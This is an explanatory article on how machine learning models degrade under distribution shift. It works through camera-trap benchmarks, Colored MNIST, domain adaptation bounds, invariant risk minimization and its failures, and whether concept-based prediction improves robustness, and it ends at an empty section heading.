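# How machine learning models hold up under distribution shift, and whether stable concepts make them more robust

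## What distribution shift is and what counts as a concept

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A model here is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a label, such as the name of a species. Its makers collect correctly labeled examples and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, rather than writing out the rule it follows. This procedure does not test the rule under conditions missing from the examples, and accuracy usually falls when those conditions occur.

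### An animal classifier at a new site

Biologists count wild animals with camera traps, cameras triggered by heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 camera-trap pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a standard image classifier on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. Among pictures that contained an animal, the classifier misidentified 19.06% from the familiar sites and 41.04% from the new ones.

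A fixed camera photographs the same bushes every day, so a model may come to rely on the background. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture down to the animal and trained again, errors fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, still more than twice as high. A change in species explains little of this gap, because all the sites lie in one region and the overall mix of species was similar in the two groups. The sites still differed in light, camera, angle and whatever scenery was left inside the crop.

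Newer models have narrowed this gap without closing it. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested several on cropped pictures from the same collection. The best, WildCLIP, builds on CLIP, a network OpenAI trained on images paired with text. Its error rate nearly doubled, from 8.3% at known sites to 15.5% at new ones. The comparison with 2018 is rough because the two studies filtered their pictures differently.

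Models lose more accuracy when they are tested farther from where they were trained. Santamaria and colleagues also added a small trainable part to CLIP and trained it on pictures from the Serengeti. Accuracy was 84.77% on African pictures and 16.17% on American pictures from new sites. The change of scenery doesn't explain the whole drop, because the model had no training examples of many of the American species. But CLIP without the African training scored 34.67% on the same American pictures, so the training cut its accuracy there by more than half.

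### Three ways for the data to change

Write X for the input and Y for the label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every pairing of the two, and distribution shift means that P(X,Y) in training differs from P(X,Y) in use. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution; data from a different one are out-of-distribution. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

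P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs given each label. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

**Covariate shift** changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Suppose an animal classifier errs on 5% of daytime pictures and 30% of night pictures. At the training sites, 80% of pictures are taken in the daytime, so the overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. At a new site, only 20% are taken in the daytime, so the error rises to 25%, even though the correct label for any given picture is the same.

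Covariate shift does not always harm a model's predictions. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk at each level of smoking. A model that predicts the risk correctly at every level needs no correction. But a straight line fitted to a curved relation will be accurate only over some range of smoking levels, and the ban may move people outside that range.

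**Label shift** changes P(Y) but leaves P(X|Y) the same. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with pneumonia, which is rare in one period and common in another. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, then among 1,000 patients, 9 with the disease and 99 without it have the shadow, so 8% of patients with the shadow have pneumonia. If 20% have pneumonia, the counts are 180 and 80, and the proportion rises to 69%. Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X), but Bayes' rule gives the correction once we know the new prevalence.

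**Shift in P(Y|X)** is a change in the rule that links inputs to labels, and the term usually refers to changes that no such correction can undo. Suppose a spam filter looks only for the word "invoice", which appeared in a fifth of all messages last year and still does. Last year 10% of those messages were spam, so the filter learned to deliver them. This year spammers use the word more, and 70% are spam. The filter's mistakes on these messages rise from 2 to 14 in every 100 messages received. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, but here the word is as common as before, so counting how often it occurs would not reveal the shift.

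The type of shift depends on what the model takes as input. If the filter also read the sender's address, the same episode might count as covariate shift, with more mail coming from bad addresses but the rule for each combination of word and address unchanged. In practice, the types also occur together. Each of Beery and colleagues' sites had its own distribution of species as well as its own lighting. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) objects that the covariate shift assumption is very strong and untestable. Checking that P(Y|X) has stayed the same requires labels from the new conditions, which are generally unavailable.

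### Environments, shortcuts and invariance

An environment, or domain, is one set of conditions under which someone collected data, such as a camera site, a hospital, or a style of phrasing a question. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. It takes little account of environments, and the model can use any feature that lowers the average error.

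Liu and colleagues use a classifier that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Suppose that in 95 of 100 training pictures, the waterbirds are on water and the landbirds are on land. A model that classifies by background alone is right 95 times. On new pictures where half the birds are out of their usual place, it is right half the time. The background is a spurious correlation, or shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but not in other environments. Beery and colleagues show a similar problem in a commercial image-labelling service. It recognized a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", which all fit the scene but leave out the cow.

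An invariant feature, the opposite of a shortcut, has the same relation to the label in every environment. For example, the shape of a duck's bill is as good a sign of a duck in a car park as on a lake. But both kinds of feature predict well in the training data. If that data comes from a single environment, the average error gives no reason to prefer the bill to the lake, and ERM may well produce a model that relies on the lake if it is easier to detect.

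### Confidence is also a prediction

Most classifiers report a confidence with each answer, such as 90% that a photo shows a coyote. This number estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the estimate can be wrong. If about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct, the model is calibrated at that level; if only 60 are, it is overconfident. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. For example, a classifier that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated, even though it is often wrong.

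Under distribution shift, models often become inaccurate and overconfident at the same time. Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognizers trained on clean recordings that did very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident, and several of them had seen this in their own work. The combination is worse than either fault alone because people use confidence to decide which cases to check. If only low-confidence diagnoses go to a doctor for review, a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence may go unchecked.

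### Representations and concepts

A neural network turns pixels into a label by computing a series of long lists of numbers. Each list is an internal representation of the input. Liu and colleagues divide the model into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a representation, and a prediction head, which turns the representation into a label. Training shapes both, and usually nobody decides what the individual numbers stand for. The representation of a bird photograph may combine information about the bill and the colour of the water in a way that no person could interpret.

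A concept is a nameable property of an input, such as "striped", "webbed feet", "narrowed joint" or "toxic", that sits between the raw data and the label. Two people can look at the same X-ray and discuss whether the joint is narrowed without knowing anything about the model. A representation, by contrast, is internal to the network, and whether a concept can be recovered from it is an open question in each case. Some designs, most notably concept bottleneck models, make the concepts explicit by requiring the model to predict them first and then predict the label from them.

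The word "concept" also has an older meaning. Much of the literature uses "concept shift" or "concept drift" for a shift in P(Y|X), where "the concept" is the whole rule from inputs to labels. In a "concept layer", concepts are the intermediate properties between inputs and labels. From here on, "concept" has only this newer meaning, and a change in the rule is still called a shift in P(Y|X).

One proposed remedy for distribution shift is to predict through concepts. Raw observations vary with the camera, the hospital or the phrasing, but the relation between concepts and the label may stay the same. For example, a bobcat has a short tail and tufted ears in both an infrared photo and a white-flash photo, though almost every pixel differs between them. A model that uses the tail and ears to identify the animal might therefore still work at a new site where a model that predicts directly from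 pixels fails.

This works only if the relation between concepts and label stays the same in the new environment and the model can still detect the concepts there. Either condition can fail without the other. The concept detector is itself a trained model, so the same shifts can affect it. If it classifies each of three concepts correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all three right in 86% of pictures. If a new camera lowers each accuracy to 80%, it gets all three right in only 51%, even though the bobcat's anatomy hasn't changed. Having a name also doesn't guarantee that a concept is stable. For example, "standing in water" is a valid concept but a poor guide to what kind of bird is in the picture.

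Philosophers asked how to tell which properties will carry over long before machine learning researchers did, as David Corfield points out in his chapter for Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are green if first observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen before that date is both green and grue, so the same observations support two incompatible predictions about emeralds found later. Everyone trusts "green", but the data alone give no reason to prefer it. Corfield argues that the reason comes from background knowledge, especially knowledge of causes. A traveller who sees an unknown animal suckling its young can infer a great deal about its anatomy, and its colour and location hardly matter. But if the first 20 animals of the species all have a bald patch, the traveller suspects a local skin disease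 rather than a trait of the species. Naming concepts is one way to give a model some of this background knowledge, but the choice of concepts limits how well the model can do.

The camera-trap work of Santamaria and colleagues is an early test of something close to the idea. It assumes that written descriptions of a species stay consistent across regions while images do not. In their system, WildIng, one language model describes each species and a second model describes each photograph. The system then compares both the photograph and its description with the species texts. After training in Africa, it identified 39.96% of the American animals at the harder set of sites. A version that used only the photograph's description identified 26.66%, and one that used the photograph without either kind of generated description identified 37.18%. The descriptions therefore helped a little when added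 to the photograph but were a poor substitute for it. Accuracy also depended on which language model wrote the species texts, and was between 20% and 23% with three others in place of ChatGPT. The descriptions may well be stable in principle, but a model has to produce them from an unfamiliar photograph, and much of the difficulty of the shift seems to reappear at that step.

### Where the subject came from

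Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in statistics in 2000. He proposed correcting for it by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs expected in use. In a 2009 book, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues made dataset shift a named subject in machine learning and criticized textbook methods for assuming that training and test distributions are identical. Storkey's chapter in the book sorts the causes of dataset shift into six types, including changes in how instruments measure, biased sample selection, and changes in the mix of data sources.

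In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed "robustness to distributional change" as a practical problem in AI safety. Their example was a cleaning robot that learns on factory floors and then uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. They wanted a system facing a new distribution to often perform well, and to detect when it is performing badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI could cause catastrophe, also includes the problem, but cautions that no general rule relates the size of a shift to the size of the danger. Much depends on which features changed and whether the system relied on them.

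### Kinds of evidence

A test can establish robustness only to the shifts it includes. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) studied systems that learn by trial and reward, changing one part of the task at a time. The ranking of the methods depended on which part changed, and no method was best in every case.

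Evidence on shift and concepts comes in several forms. Researchers can prove mathematically that a method must fail or succeed, but only under assumptions that a real hospital may not meet. In controlled experiments they blur the images or plant a shortcut themselves, so they know what caused the drop in accuracy but not whether that change ever occurs in practice. Benchmarks built from field data, such as the camera traps, have realistic shifts, but light, scenery and species all change at once, which makes the cause hard to isolate. Comparisons across hundreds or thousands of models can show whether accuracy on familiar data correlates with accuracy elsewhere, but not what a change in training would do. Records of deployed systems cover the failures that affect people, though the true labels are often late or missing. For concepts, the most useful experiment is to train one model with a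 concept layer and one without on the same data, test both under the same shift, and measure separately how accurately the concepts were still recognized and how well they still predicted the label.

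## Theory: why trained models fail under shift and when stable features help

### A task where colour predicts better than shape

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a test case called Colored MNIST, where a shortcut predicts the label better than the stable feature does. The task is simple enough that one can work out by hand what a training method should learn.

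The model must decide whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Arjovsky and colleagues flipped each correct label with a probability of 25%, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour agrees with the label (red for "high", green for "low") 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment, where shape still agrees 75% of the time.

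ERM pools the two training environments, and if they are equal in size, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled images. Whether shape matches the label is independent of whether colour does, so in every 100 training images, both match in about 64, only colour in 21, only shape in 11, and neither in 4. When shape and colour conflict, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule always follows colour, and shape affects only the confidence. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and computes ERM's exact solution. That solution is 94% confident when shape and colour agree and 65% confident when they conflict.

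This rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, far worse than guessing. A rule that used only shape would be right 75% of the time in both. When shape and colour agree in a test image, the ERM rule is still 94% confident but is right only 25% of the time. This is a shift in P(Y|X), because the same red 7 is usually labelled "high" in training and "low" in the test.

When Arjovsky and colleagues trained real networks with ERM, the networks averaged 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. No rule based on shape and colour alone can exceed 85% in training, so the networks had probably memorized some of the flipped labels. The test result suggests that they also used shape a little.

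ERM works as intended when it relies on colour, since colour is the better predictor in the pooled data. The only sign that colour is unreliable is that its agreement with the label differs between the training environments, and pooling hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST did something similar when they shuffled the digits to give the training and test sets similar mixes of writers. The shuffling discarded the information about which features stay predictive from one writer to another.

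### A bound on the error in a new environment

In domain adaptation, a model learns from labeled examples in one environment, the source, and unlabeled examples in another, the target. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007 that the error in the target can't exceed the sum of three terms. For a yes-or-no rule h:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d + λ

The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the amount of data grows.

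The divergence d measures how much the two environments differ for this kind of model. Any two rules that the model could learn disagree on some fraction of inputs in the source and some fraction in the target. The divergence is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve. If no rule works well in both environments, λ is large.

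To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the lowest total error. Whenever h is wrong in the target, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. They disagree in the target at most d more often than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose that in Colored MNIST the model can only follow shape, follow colour, or predict the opposite of either. The shape and colour rules disagree on 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, so d is 0.375. The best joint rule is shape, with an error of 0.25 in each environment, so λ is 0.5. The colour rule has a source error of 0.15, which gives a bound of 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025, and its true test error is 0.9. The shape rule has a bound of 1.125 and a true test error of 0.25. Both bounds exceed 100%, so they provide no guarantee. The bound is also lower for colour,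 even though its test error is higher, because d and λ are the same for every rule and only the source error differs.

Many adaptation methods try to lower the bound by changing the features. They train a feature extractor so that a discriminator network can't distinguish source features from target features, while a classifier learns to predict the source labels. This can reduce both d and the source error. But aligning the features can also increase λ, which depends on target labels that aren't available during training.

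In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an example with one number as input. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. The rule "answer 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both environments, so λ is 0. Suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can separate them. But the label is now 1 above 0.5 for source features and 1 below 0.5 for target features. Any answer that is right in one environment is wrong in the other, so λ rises from 0 to 1, and a classifier that learns the source perfectly gets every target example wrong.

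Aligning features also causes errors when label frequencies differ. Suppose 1% of patients have pneumonia in one hospital and 20% in another. If the aligned features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them diagnoses pneumonia at the same rate in both. Its error rates in the two hospitals must therefore add up to at least 19 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this type. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that align features and minimize source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

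Zhao and colleagues also trained an alignment method to transfer between three digit datasets with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose within the first ten training iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. So alignment can help at first, but neither the source error nor the match between features can be used to decide when to stop training.

### Why training uses a shortcut when a perfect feature exists

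Colour in Colored MNIST contains information about the label that shape lacks, so using it improves a model's predictions in training. But models also rely on grass to identify cows, even though a cow's shape is enough in nearly any clear photograph. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why this happens, using tasks that they made as easy as possible. In these tasks, the stable feature determines the label perfectly and has the same distribution everywhere. The shortcut takes only two values in training, and the model receives it separately from the stable feature. They found two mechanisms that still lead models to learn the shortcut, which they called geometric skew and statistical skew.

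Their proofs concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results, and predict a class from the sign of the total. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions are. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent with unlimited time approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still give every training example a total at least 1 away from zero on the correct side.

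**Geometric skew** arises because a model can fit the training data with smaller weights if it uses the shortcut. Suppose a shape score is positive for cows and negative for camels, with a size of 5 in clear photos and 0.5 in unclear ones. A background score is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand, and these typical photos include both clear and unclear ones. The few exceptions all happen to be clear.

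A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 2 to bring the unclear photos up to a total of 1. One that also uses background can put a weight of 0.4 on shape and 0.8 on background. An unclear cow on grass then gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1, and a clear cow on sand gets 0.4 × 5 − 0.8 = 1.2. The max-margin classifier uses these weights because their combined size, √(0.4² + 0.8²) or about 0.9, is the smallest that gives every photo a total of at least 1. For an unclear cow on sand, the total is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier labels it "camel", although shape alone would have given the right answer.

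Real data often have this structure. Nagarajan and colleagues found on two image collections that the weights needed to fit the training set grow with the number of examples, probably because larger sets contain more hard cases. The exceptions are few, so fitting them takes smaller weights than fitting everything. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions using only the stable feature, divided by the size needed to fit all the data the same way. With background values of ±1, they proved that the shortcut's weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the cow example r is 0.2/2 = 0.1, so the weight must be at least about 0.37. As the correlation between background and label approaches 100%, the exceptions disappear, r falls towards 0 and the lower limit rises towards 1. With no correlation, r is close to 1 and the upper limit is close to 0.

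**Statistical skew** arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose now that every photo is equally clear, with a shape score of +1 or −1. The max-margin classifier then ignores the background. But at the start of gradient descent, every example has about the same influence on the weights. If the background matches the label in 95% of photos, the first steps change the background's weight in proportion to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, compared with 1 for shape, so the classifier begins with almost as much weight on background as on shape.

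Later steps reverse this because the exceptions have the highest loss, but the steps shrink rapidly as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's contribution relative to shape's declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger.

To isolate the effect of statistical skew in neural networks, they made two copies of each training image, one with a planted shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they had ten for every contradicting one. Duplicates add no new hard cases, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on this unbalanced set still relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced one. The same reasoning suggests that repeating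 the rare examples in an ordinary dataset would reduce statistical skew but leave geometric skew unchanged.

In these easy tasks, linear classifiers don't rely on the shortcut when neither skew is present. Deep networks on harder tasks can fail in other ways, for instance when the stable feature is noisy or hard to separate from the shortcut. So a trained model may not use a perfect stable feature even when one exists.

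### Finding stable features by comparing environments

Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, uses differences between environments to find stable features. It assumes that each variable depends on its direct causes plus random noise. The mechanism that produces the label from its direct causes must stay the same across environments, but the mechanisms that produce the other variables may differ. The relation between the label and its direct causes is then the same in every environment.

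Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂. For example, X₁ might be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of an illness and X₂ a blood marker that the illness raises. X₁ has variance v, Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance v, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Suppose v is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. If we predict Y from X₁ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both. If we use both variables, the best coefficients are about 0.09 for X₁ and 0.91 for X₂ in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The rule that uses both variables is more accurate in training, but it fails if a new laboratory measures the marker differently, which doesn't affect the rule based on X₁ alone.

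The method of Peters and colleagues fits a regression on every subset of the variables and checks whether the errors have the same distribution in all environments. It keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes this check. Under the method's assumptions, these variables are very likely to be direct causes of the label, though it may miss some or all of the causes.

But 30 variables have about a billion subsets, and a photograph has thousands of pixels, which don't cause one another. The test on the errors is also so strict that even the correct rule fails it in the toxin example, because the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction needs a modest number of meaningful variables, which a concept layer could supply.

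### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, tries to learn the stable features from raw data. It splits the model into a feature extractor Φ and a classifier w. It then minimizes the total training loss on one condition, which is that the same w must be the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment:

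minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w minimizes Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w.

If Φ keeps only colour in Colored MNIST, the best classifier gives a red image a 90% chance of being "high" in one training environment and an 80% chance in the other, so no single w is best in both. Features that combine colour and shape fail for the same reason. If Φ keeps only shape, the best classifier gives the label indicated by the shape a 75% chance in both environments, so the same w is best in both. This is also true if Φ discards everything, but the loss is then higher, so IRM selects shape.

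The condition is hard to impose exactly on a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

In this formula, λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ in the Ben-David bound. Φ produces the whole prediction, and w scales it up or down. If scaling the prediction would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero there, and the formula adds a penalty.

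In a worked example of this objective, the labels are −1 and +1, and the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label. The colour rule, tuned to the pooled data, predicts ±0.7, or 85% confidence. That confidence is too low where colour is 90% reliable and too high where it is 80% reliable. The slopes are −0.07 and +0.07, so the penalty, λ times the sum of their squares, is about 0.0098 × λ. The shape rule predicts ±0.5, and its slope is zero in both environments, so it has no penalty. Before the penalty, the loss summed over both environments is 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for shape, so the shape rule has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 25.

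The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained came fairly close to the ideal:

| Rule or method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM (measured) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (measured) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images (measured) | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The greyscale model did best in the test. Anyone who already knows that colour is unreliable can delete it and use ordinary training. IRM is meant for cases where nobody knows which features to delete.

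### Where invariance penalties fail

The IRM result depended partly on how the researchers chose the settings. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings by its performance in the test environment, which a real user can't do. When Kamath's group reran the experiment 100 times with random settings, IRM usually had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the IRM run that best met the training objective did notably worse in the test than a model that always predicts zero, meaning 50% confidence. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) also tested IRM on coloured digits, using a different set with two colours for each label. IRM did no better than ERM under two ways of defining the environments, while a greyscale model worked perfectly.

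A model can also rely on features that aren't invariant without increasing the penalty. Kamath and colleagues found a case where shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, so shape is the better predictor even in training. Yet the exact solution of the penalized problem, with λ approaching infinity, relies on colour more than ERM does. When colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time in the test, the loss was 0.38 for this solution, 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape rule. The solution's predictions are slightly overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they conflict. These errors cancel in each environment, so the slope is zero and so is the penalty. Adding more training environments of the same kind doesn't change the outcome as long as colour agrees with the label at least 72% of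 the time in each.

IRM can also fail when there are too few training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model of the data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, the environmental features, have a relation that varies between environments. It assumes unlimited data from each environment. When the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, linear IRM finds the best invariant rule if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution uses the environmental features, and there is a rule using only those features that has a lower training loss than the best invariant rule.

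Colored MNIST is unusually favourable because it has two training environments and only one unstable feature. X-rays from five hospitals may differ in scanner, exposure, patient position, labelling marks and many other ways. By this count, five environments would be too few, however many X-rays each hospital supplied.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can nearly satisfy IRM's penalized objective and be almost indistinguishable from the best invariant rule on training data, yet behave like ERM on almost all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. If the correlations are reversed in that environment, its accuracy is close to zero. Several later variants of IRM have the same weakness, and invariance methods rarely beat ERM on benchmarks.

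Sampling noise adds to the difficulty, because two finite samples never have exactly the same correlations, even if the underlying relation is the same. Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates in three training environments by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. The only rule that then satisfied the strict version of the linear condition was the useless one that always predicts zero. A weaker penalty avoids this but also allows some reliance on the shortcut, and no one has a principled way to choose its strength.

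A relation that is stable across the training environments may still change elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues studied environments that vary with a continuous quantity, as lighting varies with the time of day. They constructed a case where infinitely many training environments share an invariance that fails outside their range. In tasks with finitely many inputs and labels, however, an invariance shared by two environments almost always holds in the others if the probabilities vary analytically, meaning so smoothly that their behaviour over a small range determines it everywhere. This smoothness assumption seems hard to verify for a group of hospitals.

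### Whether a robust agent needs a causal model

Invariance methods use causal ideas to obtain robustness. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a result in the opposite direction, from robustness to causal knowledge. They considered an agent that makes decisions in an environment with a fixed causal structure. A shift is an intervention on one or more variables, or a random mixture of such interventions, and the agent knows which shift has occurred. Its regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible under that shift. If the regret is zero for every shift in a wide enough set, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that matter to its goal. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate causal model, which becomes more accurate as the regret falls.

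The proof infers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose one intervention causes a disease with an unknown probability p, and another prevents it completely. We apply the first to a fraction q of patients and the second to the rest, and the agent bets on whether a random patient is ill. An optimal agent bets on illness when q × p is above 50%, so if it switches its bet at q = 62.5%, p must be 80%. Repeating this with other mixtures of interventions reveals the rest of the causal model.

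Robustness in this theorem differs from the stability of the shape rule in Colored MNIST. An agent that knows the link between colour and label has reversed in the test can use colour to be right 90% of the time. The shape rule is right 75% of the time, so its regret is 15 percentage points. The rule protects against unknown changes in that link, but it can't use knowledge of a change to do better. A model can therefore be stable across environments without learning how they work.

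The theorem also has demanding conditions. It covers interventions on every relevant variable, a far wider range than any ordinary training set contains, and tasks where the agent's decision does not affect the variables it is trying to predict. It concerns what an observer could work out from the agent's behaviour, and doesn't imply that the network contains a readable causal graph or named concepts. It also doesn't provide a way to train a robust agent. But it makes it unlikely that a model could adapt well to every kind of shift by learning correlations from a single environment.

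### What general methods can promise

A method can have guarantees without assuming anything about causes if the environments are a random sample from a larger population. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) bounds the average loss in new environments drawn from the same population. For n training environments of equal size, the bound is the training loss plus two terms for model complexity and two for sampling error. For losses between 0 and 1, one of the sampling terms is 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n), and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

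This term doesn't depend on m. For a 90% guarantee, it is about 1.8 with five environments, 0.41 with 100 and 0.13 with 1,000. A loss can't exceed 1, so with five hospitals the bound rules nothing out, even if each contributes a million X-rays. Actual performance may be much better than the bound guarantees, but the bound shows why more data from the same few places is a poor substitute for data from more places.

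The complexity terms also grow when there are few environments, so a model intended for new environments should be simpler than one intended for familiar ones. Li, Gouk and Hospedales recommend ordinary ERM with stronger limits on model complexity, tuned by holding out whole environments. They argue that to show a method beats ERM in theory, researchers must prove either that it approaches the best available model faster as data accumulate or that its models extrapolate. A proof of extrapolation would probably need assumptions about how the data arise. Causal methods rely on such assumptions, and their guarantees hold only when those assumptions are true.

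### Modelling the variation instead of removing it

Invariance methods assume that the environment affects the label only through the stable features. This is false if, for example, two hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia. The same lung would then get different labels, and no feature of the X-ray could have the same relation to the label at both hospitals. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) proposes estimating such differences and averaging over them.

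In the main model, a neural network computes a score from the input, and each environment adds its own constant to that score. The constants follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and training estimates its standard deviation along with the network. A new hospital's constant is unknown, so the model averages its prediction over the distribution. For example, if an X-ray has a score of 2, the logistic formula gives an 88% chance of pneumonia. If the constants have a standard deviation of 2, the averaged probability is about 78%. The model still predicts pneumonia, but with less confidence because the hospital's constant is unknown.

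Slavutsky and Blei derived a condition under which this approach beats an invariant representation. A feature that varies with the environment may still help predict the label, so removing it is worthwhile only if the harm from its dependence on the environment outweighs the value of the lost information. They tested this on a version of Colored MNIST where colour sometimes affects the label directly. Their model came closer to the best possible accuracy than ERM, IRM and two other invariance methods in every test environment, including those where the colour effect was reversed.

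It also did best on tissue images from new hospitals and in four tests of predicting the activity of molecules with unfamiliar structures. In one of the molecule tests, its accuracy was 90.8%, against 81.0% for ERM and 86.2% for IRM, and its expected calibration error was 0.035, against 0.169 for ERM and 0.111 for IRM. The accuracy figures need some caution because in two of the four tests the model's accuracy was identical to three decimal places across repeated runs, so it may have nearly always given the more common answer. The better calibration fits the theory more directly, since averaging over environments is a way to temper confidence.

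The method is designed for good average performance over environments like those in training, and doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case. A single added constant can't represent every difference between environments. For example, one hospital might give more weight to a shadow on the lung than another, which would change the relation between the image and the diagnosis in a more complicated way than adding a constant.

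Another approach is to prepare for shifts up to a certain size. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of a shift by the average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. It bounds ERM's excess loss in the target by a quantity that grows in proportion to this distance, and gives an example showing that no slower-growing bound holds in general.

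One study compared empirical risk minimization (ERM) with two robust methods. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. A larger distance covers more shifts but makes the model more conservative, so it may do worse if the shift is small. Robust satisficing accepts a somewhat higher loss on familiar data so that the loss rises more slowly as conditions change. Distributionally robust optimization has the advantage when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known but the shift is much larger than expected, as when a warehouse manager knows that demand will rise but badly underestimates how much. Reliable learning is generally impossible with no information about the shift beyond the training sample, so both methods need some outside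 knowledge of what is likely to change.

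## Controlled experiments on accuracy: corrupted images and planted shortcuts

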